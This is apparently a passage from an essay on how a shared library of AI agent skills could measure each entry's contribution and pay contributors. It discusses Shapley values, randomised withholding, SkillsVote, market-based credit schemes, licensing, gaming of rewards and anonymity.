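On four benchmarks, the estimated values added up to between 95% and 104% of the skills' measured benefit. The gains along any order must add up to the difference between its start and its end, so this close match is weak evidence that the division is fair. A better test was to remove the lowest-valued parts first. Skills kept their performance longer this way than when Li and colleagues chose the parts by removal tests, by a language model's judgement or at random. In a separate test, a model that used the values to shorten the skills kept 69% of the text on average, and scores fell by an average of 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

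Applying the method to a library is harder. Going through 1,000 entries one at a time in a single order, with eight tasks per step, would take about 8,000 runs, and most entries would be irrelevant to those tasks. A service could instead test only the entries that an agent loaded in a given session, since three entries, for example, have only eight combinations. But if the service removes the date routine, the agent may find a near-copy elsewhere in the library, and the routine will seem worthless unless the service blocks the copy too.

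Some combinations also make no sense, because one entry can't run without another. The late-payment skill described earlier, for example, needs the date routine. Li and colleagues therefore use only orders in which each part comes after the parts it needs. Suppose success is 40% with neither entry, 50% with the routine alone, 40% with the late-payment skill alone and 80% with both. Averaging over both orders gives the routine 25 points and the skill 15. If the routine must come first, it gets 10 and the skill gets 30. The restricted version is sensible for editing a skill, but using it to set payment favours people who build on others' work over those who wrote the earlier work.

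### Why usage logs mislead

A service already records which sessions used each entry, but comparing their success rates with those of other sessions can be misleading because agents don't load skills at random. Suppose a skill for damaged invoices raises success from 90% to 95% on easy accounts and from 40% to 60% on hard ones, and agents load it mainly for the hard ones. Sessions that used the skill could then have a lower overall success rate than the others, even though the skill helps with both kinds of account.

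| Sessions | Easy accounts | Hard accounts | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the skill | 810 of 900 succeed (90%) | 40 of 100 succeed (40%) | 850 of 1,000 succeed (85%) |
| With the skill | 95 of 100 succeed (95%) | 540 of 900 succeed (60%) | 635 of 1,000 succeed (63.5%) |

The skill helps with both types of account, but in the totals it appears to lower success by 21.5 points. A service that paid by success rate would penalise the skill's author for helping with the hardest work. SkillClaw's grouping of sessions by skill has a related weakness.

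Comparing easy accounts with easy ones and hard accounts with hard ones would solve the problem here if the service knew what made an account hard, but it may not. The agent may have loaded the skill because it noticed something in the invoices that was never logged.

The service could avoid this by randomly withholding the skill 10% of the time when an agent is about to load it. Among these sessions, those with and without the skill would be equally hard on average. In the example, agents would succeed in 63.5% of the sessions where they got the skill and 45% of those where it was withheld, a benefit of 18.5 percentage points on the accounts for which agents want it.

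Withholding a skill to measure its benefit harms some users. Out of 1,000 sessions, 100 would go without the skill, and 18 or 19 of those would fail when they could have succeeded. Even then, the 95% margin of error on the benefit would be about 10 points. Smaller benefits are much harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 2 points when success is around 50%, the service would need about 9,800 sessions with the skill and 9,800 without it, which is more than most skills will ever get. Withholding the skill from that many sessions would cause nearly 200 extra failures.

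Measuring interactions between skills takes even more data. If the service independently withholds each of two skills 10% of the time, agents will be missing both in only 1% of sessions. The service can't calculate the Shapley values without a good estimate of how often agents succeed with neither skill.

A service can reduce the harm of withholding a skill by running the task twice, with and without the skill, and giving the user only the result that used it. This roughly doubles the computation, and it works only if the agent can do the task in a copy of the user's files. Otherwise it might, for example, send a payment twice. Some entries shouldn't be withheld for an experiment at all. If a bank has just changed how it exports data, withholding the warning would produce wrong accounts, and the warning is already known to be useful.

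### How SkillsVote assigns credit within a session

Another approach is to read the trajectory and judge what each skill did. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this before a session can change the library.

A language model first divides the trajectory into subtasks. Each has one objective, one main source of evidence about its outcome, and at most one associated skill. The model then judges whether each subtask succeeded and why. It may credit the skill or the agent's own exploration, or attribute a failure to the environment or to a faulty test of the result. It credits only the parts of a skill that shaped what the agent did, so a skill that was in the prompt but had no effect gets no credit.

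Suppose an agent follows the invoice skill to convert dates, then discovers that a bank omits invoice numbers on refunds. SkillsVote would credit the skill for the date conversion and the agent's exploration for the discovery. Only the discovery could change the library, because updates may come only from successful subtasks that yield something reusable. If the work on the accounts had failed because the bank's website was down, the invoice skill would not have changed.

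SkillsVote combines discoveries that support the same change, then edits an existing skill, creates a new one or does nothing. Its rule against learning directly from failures protects the library from bad explanations of what went wrong, but it also delays some useful warnings, because the library can't include a warning about a fault until an agent has found a way around it.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with Codex on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the 731 software problems in SWE-Bench Pro. The library started empty and grew as the agent worked through the tasks. They compared the system with an agent that had no library and with skill-creator, which turned finished sessions into skills without assigning credit first.

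| Benchmark and model | No library | skill-creator | SkillsVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 80.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 55.8% | 59.6% |

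SkillsVote did better than no library in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, and never did worse than skill-creator. The consistency is encouraging, but each gain is small enough to be partly luck. On the 30 hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, SkillsVote lowered success from 40.7% to 34.0% with GPT-5.2 and from 72.1% to 70.0% with GPT-5.5, and made no difference with GPT-5.4 mini.

The scores are also only indirect evidence that SkillsVote assigned credit correctly. A language model may credit a skill because the agent followed it and succeeded, even when the agent would have done the same thing without it. Withholding skills at random in a sample of sessions would show how often this happens. The service could then use the language model's judgements, which take fewer resources, for the remaining sessions.

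### Rules that pay each other

In the 1980s, John Holland proposed a way to assign credit without removal tests or a central judge. His "bucket brigade" gives each rule in a system a store of wealth. Rules that match the current situation bid for the right to act, and the winners transfer their bids to the rules that acted just before them. When a reward arrives from outside, it goes to the rules active at that moment. A rule that never receives this reward directly can still earn credit by setting up the situation for rules that do.

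Suppose three entries act in sequence to reconcile an account, and the user's approval is worth 100.

| Entry | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert dates | 70 | 80 from the next entry | 10 |
| Match payments | 80 | 90 from the next entry | 10 |
| Write report | 90 | 100 from the user | 10 |

If the date routine starts making mistakes, the matching entry will lose money when it runs after that routine, and will either go broke or be replaced by entries that bid less. The date routine's income then falls too, even though no user has complained about dates.

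Holland's systems never built long chains of rules that solved interesting problems. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, attribute this to how the systems shared rewards. Many rules were active at once, and a reward usually went to all of them, so a rule could profit by being active at the right moment even if it made the result worse. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, add that the systems could create money out of nothing.

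Eric Baum designed the Hayek machine to close these loopholes. At any time, one agent (a small program) owns the whole problem. Only the owner can act and collect rewards, until it sells the problem to the highest bidder, and payments between agents never change the total amount of money. The best version that Baum and Durdanovic describe learned to solve almost 90% of puzzles that involved copying a stack of 200 coloured blocks, using a function they gave it that counted how many blocks were already right.

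When Baum and Durdanovic deliberately broke the rule that conserved money, the agents exploited every way of creating money without solving hard problems. When they let lower bidders sometimes win, the system never solved puzzles with more than six blocks. On Rubik's cube, even the unmodified system stopped improving after a few days, with about half the cube solved.

Kwee and colleagues found a later version hard to reproduce. Their system typically learned to copy stacks of five blocks and then stalled. When they gave it five rules already known to work and created no new ones, it reached stacks of 30, so the payments could at least sustain a good set of rules. When they let it create new rules, progress slowed, probably because each new rule won its first auction and interrupted the ones that worked.

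*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives the idea with language-model agents that share one model but have different prompts. On a set of mathematics problems, agents running on Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average over runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the model's developer reports for the model working alone, though the agents had to keep their answers short, which made the task harder. Changing the rewards or the charge for staying in the population lowered the average further.

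A shared library fits this scheme badly. An agent may read the date skill and the bank note together and use both at once. Neither entry then sets up the other, so it is unclear which should pass credit to which. The scheme would also reward entries that encourage overly generous refunds, because customers rate those highly.

### Payment through a better service

Even a perfect measure of credit wouldn't settle what a contributor deserves. The simplest position is that users need no separate payment because they get a better service. The Munich company contributes a lesson about credit notes and receives hundreds of lessons from others. Without payments, the service doesn't have to measure each contribution, and nobody has a financial reason to submit junk.

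This works well if companies give and receive similar amounts, but less well for a specialist firm whose agent learns things that beginners need. The beginners have little to teach it in return, and some may also be its competitors.

A shared library also allows free riding. Suppose each contribution costs the company that makes it 50 euros in staff time and risk to its secrets, and saves each of 1,000 companies 1 euro. If all of them contribute, each gains a net 950 euros. But a company gets back only 1 euro from its own contribution, so it does better by keeping its lessons private and using everyone else's.

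Free riding is a smaller problem if agents contribute automatically, because the sessions happen anyway and sharing them takes almost no staff time. The main remaining drawback for contributors is the risk of exposing secrets. A service could also restrict the library to companies that share their sessions. That might bring in more contributions, but a company with confidential work would have to choose between protecting its secrets and having a competitive agent, and other companies could qualify by sharing worthless sessions.

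### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues reject the usual exchange of free services for data. They argue that companies treat data as capital created by observing people, although users do part of the work. In their view, this weakens users' reasons to contribute good data and concentrates the gains, while treating data at least partly as labour would restore a market for it. They expect the few dominant companies that buy or collect most data to resist, and suggest competition, a data labour movement or regulation as a counterweight.

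Their argument is stronger for agents than for much of the data that websites collect. A bookkeeper who corrects an agent's exchange rates is doing skilled work, and a library can pass on her correction almost directly. But it isn't obvious who should be paid. She made the correction, her employer paid for her time, and the agent turned the correction into a general rule.

The sums may also be small. At $2 per million tokens, the 80,000 tokens that skills saved in a typical MUSE-Autoskill run are worth 16 cents. If contributors were paid 10% of that saving, they would receive $160 after 10,000 uses, or $8 each if the skill came from the sessions of 20 companies. Each run in that experiment used about 500,000 tokens, which cost $1, so dividing the credit precisely with a 1,860-run test would cost about $1,860, far more than the contributors would receive.

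Counting tokens understates the value of a skill that prevents a serious mistake. Individual payments make the most sense for rare and valuable contributions, such as a tax specialist's method for a difficult case. A service's operator could offer a fixed price for a skill the operator knows is missing, as an employer would for other work, without calculating the skill's effect on every session.

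### Open licences

A third view comes from software, where many programmers publish code under licences that let anyone use and change it. These licences can require users to name the author, and some require people who distribute a changed version to share it on the same terms. People have published over a million skills in the Agent Skills format, so the lack of payment for each use hasn't prevented a large supply.

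Licences suit skills that a person chose to write and publish better than they suit lessons from users' sessions, because nobody deliberately wrote those lessons or chose terms for them. Copyright also generally protects the wording of a skill but not the facts in it. Once the library includes the fact that a bank omits invoice numbers on refunds, anyone can write a new entry with the same fact. A company that improves an open skill but runs it only on its own servers may not count as distributing it, so it may have no duty to share the improvement.

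An open licence and access to a better service are probably enough for most ordinary entries. It is unclear whether they would be enough for lessons whose owners lose something by sharing them.

### How contributors could game the rewards

Any payment gives authors a reason to manipulate the measure it is based on. If a service pays each time an agent loads a skill, authors will write descriptions that match as many tasks as possible. If it pays for successful sessions, they will write skills for easy tasks. Paying for popularity wouldn't solve the problem, because Liu and colleagues found that a project's popularity on GitHub is a poor guide to whether its skills are valid and ready to use.

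The Shapley value can reward copying. Suppose a skill adds 40 points, and someone copies it. The original author's credit falls from 40 to 20, and the copier gets 20 for adding nothing. If the copier submits nine copies, the copier gets 36 and the author gets 4. The removal test gives both of them zero. A service therefore has to merge duplicates, including copies that differ only in wording, before it divides the credit.

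Paying only the first person to submit a skill would discourage copying but encourage people to rush out untested work. A library also needs a rule for dividing royalties when someone revises a skill. In one version of the Hayek machine, an agent that modified another agent's program kept half of its share of the new program's profit, and the other half went to those who held rights in the earlier program. If a library followed this rule, a skill's original author would keep half the royalties after one revision by someone else but less than 0.1% after ten, even if all ten were trivial.

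Contributors could also create demand for their own work, for example by adding a subtle fault to a popular entry and later earning a reward for correcting it. Delaying payment by months, and paying only for benefits at companies unconnected with the contributor, would make this harder, but it would also make the reward less attractive to honest contributors.

### Credit and anonymity

A service has to know where each entry came from to pay contributors, but it may need to hide this to protect them. OpenKAGE puts an author's name on every code skill, which makes credit easy. In a library that companies share, competitors who saw a name beside the 7% discount would know whose terms they were.

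Hiding contributors' names from other users isn't always enough. If the service publishes how much it pays each company, a competitor could see the Munich company's income rise after an entry about carbon frames became popular.

Anonymity thresholds also distort credit. Suppose a library admits an entry once five companies support it, and the entry adds 40 points. With exactly five supporters, removing any one of them would remove the entry, so the removal test gives each company 40 points of credit, or 200 in total. With a sixth supporter, the entry would stay if any one company were removed, so the test gives all six zero credit. Each company's Shapley value falls only from 8 points to about 6.7.

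A company could receive a flat payment for taking part, not tied to any entry. This reveals little, but a company with worthless sessions would earn as much as one with valuable ones. Alternatively, an independent body could keep the list of contributors and tell the service only how much to pay in total. But the list would still exist, and a contributor who asked the body to delete its records would lose any future income from them.

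### The firm with the most instances

Pooling could also give one company a lasting advantage. The service with the most customers would have the most sessions to learn from, so it could build the best library and attract still more customers.

The advantage should fade for common problems. In the example based on Baxter's theory, nearly all the saving came from the first hundred agents, so a smaller company could come close to the leader with a fraction of its customers.

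A large service would be hardest to catch on rare problems, where pooling adds most. In the earlier example of a support threshold, a service with 100,000 customers could admit an entry for a rare problem within days, while one with 1,000 probably couldn't admit it within a year. Privacy rules that protect users would therefore widen the large service's lead.

How long the lead lasts depends partly on what the instances share. A competitor can rewrite a useful skill after seeing it, and the MUSE skills worked well in a different agent program. Merged weights are much harder to copy, and customers can't take them when they leave. Library entries also go stale, so an old library is worth less than a steady flow of new sessions, which again favours the company with the most customers.

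A dominant service would also have little reason to pay well, because contributors would have few other places to sell what their agents learned. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues want competition, organised users or regulation to correct this imbalance. An association of accounting firms, for instance, could collect its members' lessons in its own library and license them to several AI companies. It would have more bargaining power than any single firm, and its members could change supplier without losing what their agents had learned. But the association would need enough members to find rare problems, and would have to test the entries and protect its members' secrets itself.
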